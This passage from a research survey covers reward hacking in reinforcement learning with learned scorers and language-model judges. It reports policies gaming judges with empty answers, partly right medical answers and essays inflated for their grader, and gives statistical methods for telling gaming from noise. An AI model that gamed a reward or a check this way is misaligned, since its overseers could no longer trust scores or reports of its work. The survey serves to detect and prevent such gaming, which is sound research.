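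Agents trained only on this reward reached a higher game score than agents trained on the score itself. The first group's reward did not include the score, so the score can serve as a gold metric, and it showed no divergence. The first group also killed more monsters and lived longer. Agents trained on the game's own reward hurried down to levels that were too dangerous for them.

One likely reason for the good result is that the game, not the agents, wrote the text that the language model judged. An agent can't easily make the game report a kill without killing something.

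The hardest task was to find the oracle, a character deep in the dungeon. The environment gave 50 points for finding it and none for progress towards it. Agents trained on this reward combined with the learned one found the oracle in about 30% of games, while no earlier method had made real progress without human demonstrations. But the 30% is not an independent measure of success, because the environment's success check was now part of the reward.

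Klissarov and colleagues also report that a learned reward that produces sensible behaviour by itself can produce an agent misaligned with the task when it is combined with a task reward. They call this misalignment by composition. An agent that collected the 50 points without finding the oracle would be exploiting an error in the environment's programmed check, so the failure would provide little evidence about the language model's preferences.

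### Essays that improved only for their judge

Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, studied a case in which the judge reads exactly what the writing model produces. One copy of a language model revised an essay, and another copy graded each version and suggested improvements. Neither copy's weights changed. The writing model had the feedback and scores in its prompt when it wrote the next version.

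The experiment began with 23 human-written college application essays, and each went through five rounds of revision. The judge gave marks from 1 to 10 for grammar and punctuation, depth, detail and style, plus an overall mark. Pan and colleagues then hired 23 annotators with humanities backgrounds to grade the essays with the same rubric. Three annotators graded each version, and no annotator saw two versions of the same essay.

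When GPT-3.5 played both roles, the judge and the annotators gave the original essays similar marks. The judge's marks then rose well above the annotators', which fell in the last round. Both sets of marks kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. With GPT-4, the judge's marks were also too high, but the annotators' marks rose in the later rounds, so the divergence was milder. Both models are now old, and two models are too few to establish that more capable ones are safer.

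Pan and colleagues also had another copy of the judge grade each version separately, without the earlier conversation. Its marks stayed close to those of the annotators. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's explanation that the author and the judge share blind spots and drift towards essays that both misjudge. If the revised essays had some quality that misleads GPT-3.5, the separate copy should have given them high marks too.

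The judge may have given higher marks partly because it could see that the author had followed its advice, but that can't be the whole explanation either. In runs where the author and the judge saw different numbers of earlier versions, the gap between the judge's marks and the annotators' was no longer statistically significant, even when the judge saw more of the history than the author did. But each arrangement covered only 23 essays, so a moderate gap could have gone undetected.

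A judge that saw every essay fresh would probably have avoided the inflated marks here. But the experiment does not show that such a judge is safe to optimise against, because the author never received the separate copy's marks.

### A weak judge and a panel of three

Training gives a policy far more opportunities to find a judge's errors than five rounds of revision. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model to answer open questions in medicine and science, where there is no single correct answer to compare with. Each question came with a rubric, a list of criteria with weights. The judge decided whether the answer met each criterion, and the reward was

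$$R=\frac{\sum_k w_k\,g_k}{\sum_k w_k},$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$ and $g_k$ is 1 if the judge gives credit for it and 0 if not. Suppose a question about a painkiller has a criterion of weight 3 for stating the highest safe daily dose and one of weight 1 for advising a visit to the doctor if the pain continues. An answer that gets credit only for the dose earns 0.75.

The policy was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. GPT-4o-mini, which is cheap and fairly weak, was the judge in two runs, one for each subject. GPT-OSS-120B, which is more accurate and costs considerably more to run, was the judge in the other two. A panel of three stronger models from different companies, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, never supplied any reward. Every 25 training steps, the panel applied the same rubrics to the policy's answers to 300 test questions.

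With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the training reward rose sharply in both subjects, while the panel's score rose much less and then levelled off. At the end of training, the reward was still at or near its highest value but the panel's score had already passed its peak, so an engineer could not have seen from the reward alone that it was time to stop. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the two scores rose together.

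Mahmoud and colleagues also looked at new credits, meaning criteria that the judge credited at one checkpoint but not at the one before. The last column of the table gives the weighted share of these that all three panel members rejected.

| Subject | Training judge | Agreement with the panel before training | Undeserved credits, as a share of all judgements | New credits that the whole panel rejected |
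|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 10.3% | 39% → 65% |
| Medicine | GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 4.8% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | GPT-4o-mini | 75.8% | 19.8% | 63% → 75% |
| Science | GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 5.5% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

In the first row, the 10.3% counts all judgements and the 39% counts only new credits, so the step between them is not itself a sign of gaming. The rise during training is better evidence, though it has two possible causes. The policy may have learned to write answers that the judge overrates, or it may have run out of real improvements, so that mistaken credits made up a larger share of the new ones. Either way, by the end of the medical run, the panel judged about two thirds of the new credits to be wrong. The true share may be higher, because a single lenient panel member could keep a credit from being counted as wrong.

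Larger policies had the same problem. In medicine, models with 14 and 32 billion parameters also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, provided an outside check. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini, the weaker judge, reached its best score, 0.293, at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving at the end, when it reached 0.316. The GPT-4o-mini run meets Skalse and colleagues' definition of hacking after step 200, but it doesn't meet the base-policy definition because the policy finished above its starting point.

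To find out what the judges were getting wrong, Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 describe each of 53,447 undeserved credits and then grouped the descriptions:

| Error | Share |
|---|---|
| Gave credit for a criterion with several parts when the answer met only some of them | 36.0% |
| Assumed something that the answer had left unsaid | 34.6% |
| Accepted something on the right topic that was not the specific point required | 29.4% |

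GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but in nearly the same proportions, and the proportions hardly changed during training. The policy wrote more and more of the half-right answers that a lenient judge accepts, and apparently never found a special trick.

The study has only one training run for each combination of judge and subject, so some of the details could be due to chance. The overall pattern appeared in both subjects, and HealthBench supports it for medicine. Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) cite the study in *No Free Checker*, a survey of scorers for robots, as an example of a measurement that robotics still lacks. They propose reporting what share of a reward gain such a panel confirms.

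### An accurate judge with an incomplete rubric

GPT-OSS-120B applied the rubrics well, but the model trained on its rewards did better than the original only when judged by the rubric. The three panel members preferred the trained model's medical answers on 85.8% of the questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they didn't.

On a scale from 1 to 7, the panel without a rubric rated the trained model 1.07 points higher for completeness. It rated the model lower for factual correctness (by 0.85 points), relevance (1.10), conciseness (2.91) and overall quality (1.02). In science, the trained model came closer to the original but won only 37.6% of the comparisons.

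The rubrics probably contributed to this. In a sample of 500 questions, 90.2% of the rubric weight rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a certain format, and only 8.6% rewarded them for being correct or leaving something out. During training, the share of criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first kind and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for the second. The answers also became longer and made more factual claims, including more false ones.

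Rubrics take this form because nobody can list every way an answer about chest pain might mislead, though a doctor can list the five things it must mention. Mahmoud and colleagues describe the link between the rubrics and the decline as a correlation, and they did not test whether rubrics with more penalties would prevent the decline.

The object reward in Liu and colleagues' image experiments had the same weakness, since it counted giraffes without measuring how ugly they were. In both cases, a more accurate scorer would not help, because the scorer already follows its instructions.

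It is unclear which of the two verdicts on the medical answers should count as the gold metric. The overall comparison, made without a rubric, is closer to what a patient would want to know, but it comes from the same three models, which may simply be biased against long answers. The team checked the panel's judgments on individual criteria against those of human experts, and the panel agreed with the experts about as often as experts agree with each other on comparable tasks. For the overall comparison, there are only the models' judgments.

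### Empty answers that a judge accepted

GPT-4o-mini's errors concerned answers with at least some relevant content. Other judges accept answers with none.

Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small language model, on 500 problems from the MATH collection. The judge, a much larger model called Qwen3-30B, received the question, the policy's response and the correct answer, and replied "yes" or "no". The team repeated the training with ten random seeds, and each run produced 8,000 responses. A program compared the responses with the correct answers to give a rough gold metric.

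In five of the ten runs, the judge accepted at least 200 wrong responses, which Li and colleagues call a collapse. That threshold is only 2.5% of the responses, so the term includes some fairly mild cases. The judge accepted an average of 655 wrong responses per run, but Gupta and Joshi report a median of 168, so a few runs must have had far more than the rest. Overall, about half of the rewarded responses were wrong. On GSM8K, a set of simpler word problems, three of ten runs collapsed.

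Across both sets of problems, 88% of the 13,190 false positives were empty responses from the policy that the judge marked as correct. More than 200 others were filled with stock phrases that typically surround a chat between a user and an assistant.

An empty response is probably the easiest exploit for a language model to find, because the model only has to stop immediately. This policy also had more to gain from the exploit than a more capable one would, because it solved only about 15% of the problems and so got little reward from solving them. When Li and colleagues used a policy with 7 billion parameters, three runs produced 96, 164 and 191 false positives. None reached the threshold for a collapse, although the judge's error remained.

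After the judge was trained further on misleading responses labelled as wrong, none of the ten runs collapsed on either set of problems, and the number of empty responses it accepted fell from 11,594 to 74. The experiment covers only one training method and one kind of task, but with ten seeds per condition it is stronger than most of the evidence on language-model judges.

Results with another judge again show how little a fixed test can reveal. This judge, a model built specifically to check answers, had rejected nearly all the misleading responses in the team's earlier tests. But when it supplied the reward, all five runs collapsed. When a solution broke off before reaching an answer, the judge made up an answer itself and accepted the solution.

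### Putting a check around the judge

A designer can also limit what the language model judges. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents that use simulated phone apps such as email and a calendar. Its checker compares every action that changes something with the actions a correct solution requires. A program checks the order and timing of the actions and fixed details such as a message's recipient. A language model judges only free text, such as the message's wording.

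In one case, an agent's outputs overwhelmed the language model judge until the team added another check. An agent can therefore game a judge even when the judge scores only a small part of the task.

The limit still helps a great deal. On 450 hand-labelled attempts, the complete checker agreed with the labels 98% of the time, compared with 72% for a language model judging the whole attempt alone. Of the attempts the complete checker passed, 99% were real successes, compared with 53% of those the language model passed. These figures come from a fixed set of attempts, so they may overstate how reliable the checker would be as a reward.

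### How the exploits compare with those in pictures

In some exploits, which are content-free, the policy earns reward without attempting the task. In others, it attempts the task but falls short in a way the scorer does not detect. The table lists the language-model cases alongside some of the earlier ones.

| Experiment | What earned undeserved reward | Content-free? | When a gold metric showed it |
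|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, maths | Empty responses | Yes | Average false positives per run passed 200 near step 200 of 500 |
| Mahmoud and colleagues, medicine | Half-right or loosely related answers | No | HealthBench score peaked at step 200 |
| Pan and colleagues, essays | Revised essays | No | Human marks fell in the fifth and last round |
| Gumbsch and colleagues, nut and peg | Picking up the nut without placing it | No | Success was zero throughout |
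| Luo and colleagues, drawers | Opening the wrong drawer | No | Only through a separate count of wrong-drawer attempts |
| Black and colleagues, animals | A number written into the picture | No | No gold metric, but plain to anyone who looked |

Content-free exploits seem to come more easily in text. Gupta and Joshi report that in the run where a policy collapsed onto an opening phrase, 94% of its outputs became the words "Thought Process:". A robot cannot earn reward with an empty answer, since the camera still shows a closed drawer, and an image generator always has to draw something. The nearest equivalent among the image experiments is probably Clark and colleagues' generator, which drew almost the same picture for every prompt. This didn't lower its reward because the aesthetic predictor ignores the prompt.

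An empty answer is also the easiest exploit to notice. Responses in the last 30 steps averaged 34 words with the original judge and 85 with the improved one, so a plot of response length would have revealed the problem. In the medical runs, however, the answers grew longer and looked more thorough. It took three strong models checking individual criteria to find the errors there, and a comparison without the rubric to find the decline in quality.

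The step numbers in the table aren't a fair way to compare how quickly the exploits began, because a step covers a different amount of training in each experiment. Even with a single kind of judge, the delay varies widely. Gupta and Joshi report that in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), where the researchers planted eight biases in a judge, policies began to exploit six of them after 68 to 478 steps and never exploited the other two.

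A gold metric also can't reveal an exploit that works on it too, because the training reward and the gold score then rise together. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment that compared judges that reason before answering with judges that don't. Policies gamed the non-reasoning judges at every size, which a separate gold judge revealed. Policies trained with reasoning judges scored well with the gold judge, but partly because their outputs misled it as well. One of them won 89.6% of its comparisons on a creative-writing benchmark.

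## When is a gap evidence of gaming?

The drawer robot's average score rose from 0.2 to 0.9 while it went on opening the drawer in 5% of its attempts. To conclude from this that the robot gamed the scorer, an engineer needs four premises:

1. The proxy reward rose.
2. The gold metric did not.
3. The gold metric is a valid measure of what the scorer was meant to reward.
4. No innocent cause explains the gap.

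The training log shows whether the first premise holds. The other three are harder to check, because luck, a weak learner or a badly chosen test can produce similar curves.

Some of the gap at the end of training may have been there from the start, so a large final gap is not enough to show gaming. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* suggests subtracting the starting gap. The drawer robot's score began 0.15 above its success rate and ended 0.85 above it, so the gap grew by 0.70. If the scorer had overstated success by the same amount throughout, the gap would not have grown. The subtraction works only when score and success are on the same scale.

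### Selection error

Suppose a scorer's output equals the true quality of a picture plus an error that has nothing to do with quality. Someone generates many pictures and keeps those with high scores. Some of them are good, and others are pictures that the scorer happened to overrate. If the quality $X$ and the error $Z$ are independent and normally distributed, Gao and colleagues give the expected quality of an output with score $\hat x$ as

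$$\mathbb{E}[X\mid\hat X=\hat x]=\mathbb{E}[X]+\big(\hat x-\mathbb{E}[X]-\mathbb{E}[Z]\big)\frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X)+\text{Var}(Z)}.$$

When quality and error vary equally, the fraction is one half, so pictures that score 2.0 above average are only 1.0 better than average. This gap appears even though the scorer has no particular flaw that a generator could learn to trigger.

In this model, quality always rises with the score. If the score rises by 4.0, quality rises by 2.0. The model therefore does not explain a gold metric that falls while the score rises, and Gao and colleagues draw this conclusion about their own curves.

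A plateau is harder to interpret because a small test could easily miss a small true gain. If the variance of the error is nine times the variance of quality, quality rises only a tenth as much as the score, so a score gain of 2.0 brings a true gain of 0.2.

The fraction is also the slope of the line that best predicts quality from score. An engineer can estimate it before training by measuring both on a few hundred outputs of the starting policy. If quality later rises by much less than this slope predicts, this simple kind of selection error can't explain the whole gap. The slope also converts units of score into units of quality, so the test works for scores that have no natural scale.

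Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, call this kind of selection error regressional Goodhart. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once someone tries to maximise it. They also describe three other variants. In extremal Goodhart, optimisation reaches outputs so unusual that the old relationship between score and quality no longer holds, as when a proxy keeps rewarding length that no longer helps. In causal Goodhart, an intervention changes how the score relates to the goal, as when the drawer robot's gripper hides the closed drawer from the camera. Adversarial Goodhart involves another party with its own goals. The usual example is a story, perhaps untrue, that British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras, which led people to breed them.

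These effects often occur together. Manheim and Garrabrant regard the regressional effect as unavoidable, because selecting on any inexact score also selects for its error. Finding this effect in a training run is therefore not evidence of gaming.

The result that quality keeps rising depends on how the errors are distributed. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso studied heavy-tailed errors in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), where huge values are rare but far more common than under a normal distribution. With such errors, an output with an extremely high score may be more likely to be badly overrated than extremely good. They prove that, even with a KL penalty, some policies can reach arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the starting model. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if the error has a heavier tail than quality, quality can even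 decline as the score rises among the highest-scoring outputs.

Errors unrelated to quality can, in principle, make the gold metric plateau or fall. But Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of existing reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed error. For reward models like these, a clear fall in the gold metric is still evidence of something more than selection error.

### Noise in the gold metric

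The gold metric also has errors. If a robot's true success rate is $p$, its measured success rate over $n$ attempts will be within $1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$ of $p$ about 95% of the time. At a true success rate of 60%, this margin is about 10 percentage points either way for 100 attempts and 21 points for 20.

The difference in success rate between two checkpoints is more uncertain than either rate alone, because both are measured with error. If success drops from 60% to 50% in tests of 100 attempts each, the 95% interval for the drop is 10 points plus or minus 14, which includes zero. An 80% chance of detecting a real drop of this size would require about 385 attempts at each checkpoint. Many reported drops in robot success are therefore inconclusive on their own.

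Testing many checkpoints can also make success appear to peak and then fall when it hasn't changed. Suppose the true success rate stays at 60% throughout training, and the engineer runs 20 attempts at each of ten checkpoints. The best of the ten results will be about 77% on average, so any results after it will usually look like a decline.

In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a model trained on medical rubrics reached a gold score of 31.2% near step 240, then declined while the proxy climbed to 72%. Ordinary selection error doesn't produce this pattern. But 31.2% is the best result from the whole run, and the average over steps 400 to 600 was 28.2%, so part of the 3-point fall could be luck at the peak. The same study's science run is much more convincing, because the score fell from a best of 67.5% to a later average of 50.4%.

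Testing both checkpoints on the same questions reduces the noise, because easy and hard questions then affect both results equally. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a language model on legal questions. On 84 held-out questions, its accuracy was 50.0% at step 15, 44.0% at step 30 and 33.3% at step 45. The first drop is weak evidence of gaming, because it was only five questions and the proxy reward had barely moved between those two steps. The second drop makes a real decline more likely, but the test is still small.

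A comparison of the original and fully trained models on 320 questions leaves no such doubt. Only the original model was right on 141 of them, and only the trained model was right on 4. If training had made no difference, these 145 questions should have split about evenly. A McNemar test, which uses only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, puts the probability of a split at least this lopsided at about $8\times10^{-37}$. A robotics team can run the same test by starting both policies from identical situations.

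More attempts or questions reduce only the error in measuring one trained policy. To find out whether another training run would give the same result, the team has to repeat the training with different random seeds.

### A learner that could not do the task

A gold metric may stay flat because the learner would have failed with any reward. To check this, the engineer can train the same learner directly on the gold metric, with everything else unchanged. If the metric then rises, the learner could have done better than it did with the learned reward.

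Egashira and colleagues prepared for this comparison in their arithmetic experiments by adjusting the difficulty of the sums until both models could go from about 20% correct to about 90% with an error-free checker. The difficulty of the sums therefore could not explain why one model later stalled at 54% with a flawed checker.

If the learner also fails when trained on the gold metric, the result is harder to interpret. A reward of 1 for an open drawer and 0 for anything else is perfectly accurate, but a robot that starts with random movements may never earn it. The failure would then show that the robot can't learn from such a rare reward, though it might well learn from a better one. Rewarding the robot for how far the drawer has moved would make the comparison fairer.

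When a task has no gold reward to train on, a more accurate scorer can serve instead, as in the medical experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues. Their model kept improving on HealthBench when trained with the stronger judge, so the model's limits did not cause its decline with the weaker one.

A weak learner explains why success stayed flat, but not why the score rose. The rise may come from real progress. If a scorer gives 0.5 for a firm grip on a drawer handle, a robot that learns to grip the handle but can't pull hard enough to open the drawer deserves its higher score. Recording the grip separately would distinguish this robot from one that raises its score by parking its gripper in front of the camera. This ambiguity doesn't arise with a signal-limited failure, because the score stays low too.

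### A gold metric that measures something else

Suppose a generator trained on an aesthetic score makes prettier pictures that match their prompts less well. The aesthetic score rises while a separate text-alignment score falls. But the aesthetic predictor doesn't take the prompt as input, and if people agree that the pictures are prettier, its higher scores are correct. The pictures match their prompts less well because training rewarded only beauty.

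Users may dislike this result as much as gaming. It also meets Skalse and colleagues' definition of hacking if the true reward includes both aesthetic quality and matching the prompt, and falls overall. But it needs a different remedy from gaming. A second reward for matching the prompt would probably help, while a more accurate aesthetic scorer would not.

Human raters can check the scorer by judging the same quality it was built to measure. Here, they would compare pictures from before and after training and choose the more attractive one, ignoring the prompt. If they prefer the earlier pictures while the aesthetic score favours the later ones, the scorer is wrong. If they also prefer the later ones, the run shows a trade-off.

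A gap is less clear evidence of gaming for scorers like PickScore, which are supposed to reflect people's overall preference. A picture that is prettier but less accurate may deserve a higher or a lower score, depending on how much people care about each quality, so raters have to judge the picture as a whole.

One sensible gold metric can also rise while another falls in the same run. Hong and colleagues' smaller generator scored higher on the WISE benchmark after training, while some of their other scores fell. A researcher who checks eight metrics after training will often find at least one that declined, so it helps to decide beforehand which metric counts as success.

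### The same exploits with and without a fall

A real flaw in a scorer may or may not make success fall. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) demonstrated this with a small simulation in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which come from automatic checks.) Each of the eight prompts had 48 possible answers, of which 16 were correct, 16 were exploits (wrong answers that the checker accepted) and 16 were wrong answers that it rejected. Correct answers and exploits earned the same reward.

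The policy had only four adjustable parameters, shared by all prompts, so making one answer more likely also affected others with similar features. Every run started with the checker accepting two thirds of the policy's answers, but the researchers varied how many of those were exploits.

Let $p_G$ be the probability of a correct answer, $p_H$ the probability of an exploit, $p=p_G+p_H$ the probability that the checker accepts an answer, and $q=p_H/p$ the exploits' share of accepted answers. Moya and colleagues show that during training

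$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_H}{p_G}=p(1-p)\Big[\ell+q\,\|\bar s_H-\bar s_G\|^2\Big].$$

Each $\bar s$ is the direction in which the parameters would move to make that group of answers more likely. When the bracket is positive, exploits become more likely relative to correct answers.

The second term in the bracket is never negative, and it grows with $q$. As exploits become more common, they earn more of the total reward, which makes them more common still. The first term is $\ell=(\bar s_H-\bar s_G)\cdot(\bar s_G-\bar s_N)$, where $N$ stands for rejected answers. It is negative when learning to prefer correct answers over rejected ones also favours correct answers over exploits.

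At the start of the simulation, $\|\bar s_H-\bar s_G\|^2$ was 4. For example, when exploits made up 10% of accepted answers and $\ell=-1$, the bracket was $-1+0.1\times4=-0.6$.

| Exploits among accepted answers at the start | $\ell$ at the start | Bracket at the start | Correctness during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −1 | −0.6 | Rose |
| 30% | −1 | +0.2 | Rose, then fell |
| 50% | −1 | +1.0 | Fell throughout |
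| 30% | +1 | +2.2 | Rose briefly, then fell |
| 30% | −3 | −1.8 | Rose |

Exploits were present from the start and reward rose in all five settings, but correctness fell in only three. In the second row, correct answers first became more common as rejected ones became rarer, even though exploits were growing faster. Correct answers declined once there were fewer rejected answers left to replace.

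The last two rows had the same initial share of exploits as the second row. Moya and colleagues changed only the features of the rejected answers, and this made correctness fall early in one case and not at all in the other. So even an engineer who knew the initial share exactly could not have predicted the outcome from it.

The reward curve would not have helped either. Moya and colleagues prove that the training record would look the same if every accepted answer were correct, because training uses only the checker's verdicts. Evidence that the checker accepted wrong answers has to come from outside that record, such as from knowledge of the task or someone checking the answers.

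The simulation is very simple. It calculates each update exactly, and its checker never rejects a correct answer. The simulation is good evidence that a flawed checker need not make real success fall, but the 10%, 30% and 50% figures are not thresholds for a real scorer.

### What makes the case for gaming strong

Examining high-scoring failures can reveal what earned the reward. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, an automatic procedure revised a language model's prompt. After one revision, the share of the model's explanations that a judge accepted rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the model's precision at identifying defects did not change. These numbers alone would show only a plateau, but the explanations had also adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary, which makes this a convincing case of gaming.

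Any imperfect scorer overrates some failures, so a researcher who searches for examples will find them. These examples are better evidence of gaming if they share a feature that was less common before training.

The scorer's error rate can show this change. Egashira and colleagues point out that random errors occur at a constant rate throughout training. If a scorer accepted 2% of failures at the start and 95% at the end, as in the drawer example, its errors can't be random.

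A scorer's error rate on failed attempts can rise somewhat even without gaming. As a policy improves, more of its remaining failures may be near misses, which are harder for a scorer to recognise as failures. Comparing error rates for the same type of failure, such as attempts in which the gripper never touches the handle, avoids this problem.

The most direct evidence comes from correcting the suspected flaw and training again. When Luo and colleagues reset the other objects in the images that Robometer scored, training no longer made wrong-drawer failures much more common. Moya and colleagues ran a similar test with a small language model that had to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules. The checker tested only the last two digits of the answer. Each prompt contained a hint that began wrongly but ended in the correct two digits, so copying the hint earned full reward.

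After ordinary training, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. The team then repeated the training, using true labels for accepted answers to push the model away from exploits. This raised correctness to 97.2%, or 95.2% when only a quarter of the accepted answers had labels. The model could evidently do the task, but rewarding exploits had stopped it. The researchers had built the flaw and the hint themselves, so they already knew what to correct.

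A failed repair is less informative. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes an AI agent trained to search and answer questions with citations. The agent could earn separate points for searching, citing and using the right format. Its reward was about 0.50 while the share of held-out answers that exactly matched the reference fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. The engineers doubled the maximum length of its output, but performance collapsed again.

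This is decent evidence that the length limit was not the main cause, but other causes remain possible. *What Broke & Why* treats it as proof that the reward's structure was the cause. A better test would be to change how the agent earns those points, keep everything else the same, and check whether accuracy recovers.

### When there is no gap

A scorer can reward many wrong answers without making the policy noticeably worse. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small language models to write short Python programs and rewarded them using tests, which can accept wrong answers just as learned scorers can. One version used the original tests, about three per task, and the other used about 105 extra tests per task. Both versions used the same 250 tasks, random seeds and amount of compute, and Zhang fixed the main analyses in advance.

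The original tests inflated the reward by 8.37 percentage points, but on held-out tasks the models trained with the extra tests finished only 0.20 points ahead of those trained without them, with a likely upper limit of 0.75 points. Both versions improved on the starting model, so someone comparing reward with held-out success would have seen both rise.

Zhang then examined all 2,821 programs from the main model's training that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. About 48% were definitely wrong. Zhang did not confirm a real bug in the rest, so part of the apparent inflation may have come from the extra tests, which served as the gold metric.

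The rate of false positives was the same at the beginning of training as later, and the untrained models already wrote the same wrong programs. Zhang concludes that training probably reinforced existing mistakes without teaching the models to seek out weaknesses in the tests. The data fit this conclusion, but they come from models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and mostly from runs of 400 steps. Longer runs or more capable models could give different results.

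The gold metric can look healthy even when the policy has thoroughly learned an exploit. Egashira and colleagues used the error-free checker at every tenth step and a flawed one at the others. In the runs that had previously reached a plateau, this mostly brought accuracy close to the level of error-free training, because every tenth step rewarded only correct sums. But the models usually kept producing the trigger, now together with correct arithmetic, and the flawed checker still came to accept nearly every wrong answer.

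## What gold metric did each study need, and how often was there one?

Researchers need a gold metric to tell gaming from luck or a weak learner, and whether one exists depends largely on the task. The table below compares 18 studies that optimised a learned scorer, 14 of which are the robot, game, image and text experiments already described. It leaves out experiments in which researchers planted the scorer's errors or used one reward model as the ground truth for another, because those had a gold metric by design.

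The other four propose new training methods. *MVR* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained simulated robots on the usual task reward plus a score from ViCLIP, which compares a video with a sentence, much as CLIP does with a picture. *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tuned Stable Diffusion on the LAION aesthetic predictor and also trained a model to design DNA. *Calibrated Multi-Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models* (Lee, Li and colleagues, 2025) used three scorers: MPS for overall preference, VQAscore for how well a picture matches its prompt, and VILA for beauty. *Reward Fine-Tuning Two-Step Diffusion Models via Learning Differentiable Latent-Space Surrogate Reward* (Jia, Nan and colleagues, 2024) tuned image generators that need only one or two steps, mainly on ImageReward.

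| Study | Scorer used as reward | Gold metric, or nearest thing to one | Supplied by | When | Divergence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baumli and colleagues | CLIP | True reward | Simulated house, emulated phone | Throughout | No |
| Klissarov and colleagues | Network trained on Llama 2's choices | Game score | The game | Throughout | No |
| Gumbsch and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-8B | Task success | Simulator | Throughout | Yes, on Assemble-Nut |
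| Schroeder and colleagues | SOLE-R1, GPT-5 and others | True task reward | Simulator, for 34 of 40 tasks | End | High final scores with almost no success, mostly with general-purpose VLMs |
| Luo, Xu and colleagues | Robometer, RoboReward | Which drawer opened | Simulator | Before and after | Mostly hidden, since right and wrong drawers both rose |
| Luo, Zhang and colleagues | ViCLIP plus task reward | Return or success rate | Simulator | End, with curves for two tasks | None reported |
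| Li and colleagues | Qwen3-30B as judge | Match with the correct answer | Program | Throughout | Yes, in 5 of 10 runs on MATH |
| Rocamonde and colleagues | CLIP | Correct pose | One of the authors | End | No for five poses, unclear for three |
| Zhang and colleagues | ImageReward | Preferred picture | Five raters per prompt | End | Yes, between methods |
| Pan and colleagues | GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 as judge | Essay marks | Three annotators per version | Every round | Yes, mainly with GPT-3.5 |
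| Black and colleagues | LLaVA-based score, ImageReward | Aesthetic score, for ImageReward | Learned scorer | Throughout | Mild |
| Clark and colleagues | HPSv2, PickScore, CLIP and others | PickScore, for HPSv2 | Learned scorer | Several stages | Visible in the pictures |
| Liu and colleagues | PickScore | Other image scores | Learned scorers | End | Not in the scores, though the pictures became alike |
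| Hong and colleagues | HPSv2, ORM and others | Other image scores, WISE | Learned scorers, GPT-4o | Throughout, except WISE | On some scores |
| Lee, Kim and colleagues | LAION aesthetic predictor | ImageReward, CLIPScore | Learned scorers | Throughout | Yes, in rival methods |
| Jia and colleagues | ImageReward | ImageReward on new prompts | The same scorer | Throughout | None shown |
| Mahmoud and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini or GPT-OSS-120B as judge | Panel's verdict, HealthBench | Language models | Every 25 steps for the panel | Yes, with the weaker judge |
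| Lee, Li and colleagues | MPS, VQAscore, VILA | The other scores, two benchmarks | Mostly learned models | End | Slight, in a rival method |

In the first seven studies, a program supplied the gold metric. Six of these used a simulator or a game, and the seventh used an answer key. Three others had human ratings, and seven more relied only on learned scorers. The study in the last row is hard to classify. Its main results come from scorers and benchmarks, but the paper also cites Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for hiring online workers, so people may have rated some of the pictures.

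These numbers describe only this sample. Many of the studies are in the table because they looked for reward gaming, so the table probably overstates how often divergence occurs. There is also a bias in the other direction, because a study can report a divergence only if it measures something besides its reward. "None shown" may simply mean that nobody took a measurement that could reveal one.

### Why robots have a record and pictures do not

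A simulator must track a drawer's position to calculate how the drawer moves. Reading that number takes almost no extra computation, so researchers can do it at every training step. Somebody has to write the rule for success, but later studies can reuse it. Luo, Zhang and colleagues took 19 tasks from two existing benchmarks, HumanoidBench and Meta-World, and used the success measures that came with them.

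An image generator has no such record. It works with numbers for pixels or compressed pixels, and you can't tell from them whether the raccoon looks right, so a person or a program has to check the finished picture.

People would have to look at thousands of pictures to rate a whole training run. In each evaluation, Lee, Kim and colleagues generated 32 pictures for each of 40 prompts, or 1,280 pictures. They plotted results every ten epochs (rounds of training), so a run of 100 epochs comes to 12,800 pictures, and they repeated each run with three random seeds. A learned scorer can rate all of these unattended.

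Human evaluation takes many judgements even for a single comparison. Zhang and colleagues asked five raters about each of 400 prompts, so comparing two finished generators took 2,000 judgements. Evaluating ten saved versions of one generator in the same way would take 20,000.

Using fewer judgements is risky because people often disagree, as ImageReward's annotators did on about a third of pairs. If people prefer the later of two versions 55% of the time, a study needs about 780 independent judgements to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Five raters looking at the same pair don't count as five independent judgements, since they may all be reacting to the same flaw, such as an extra leg.

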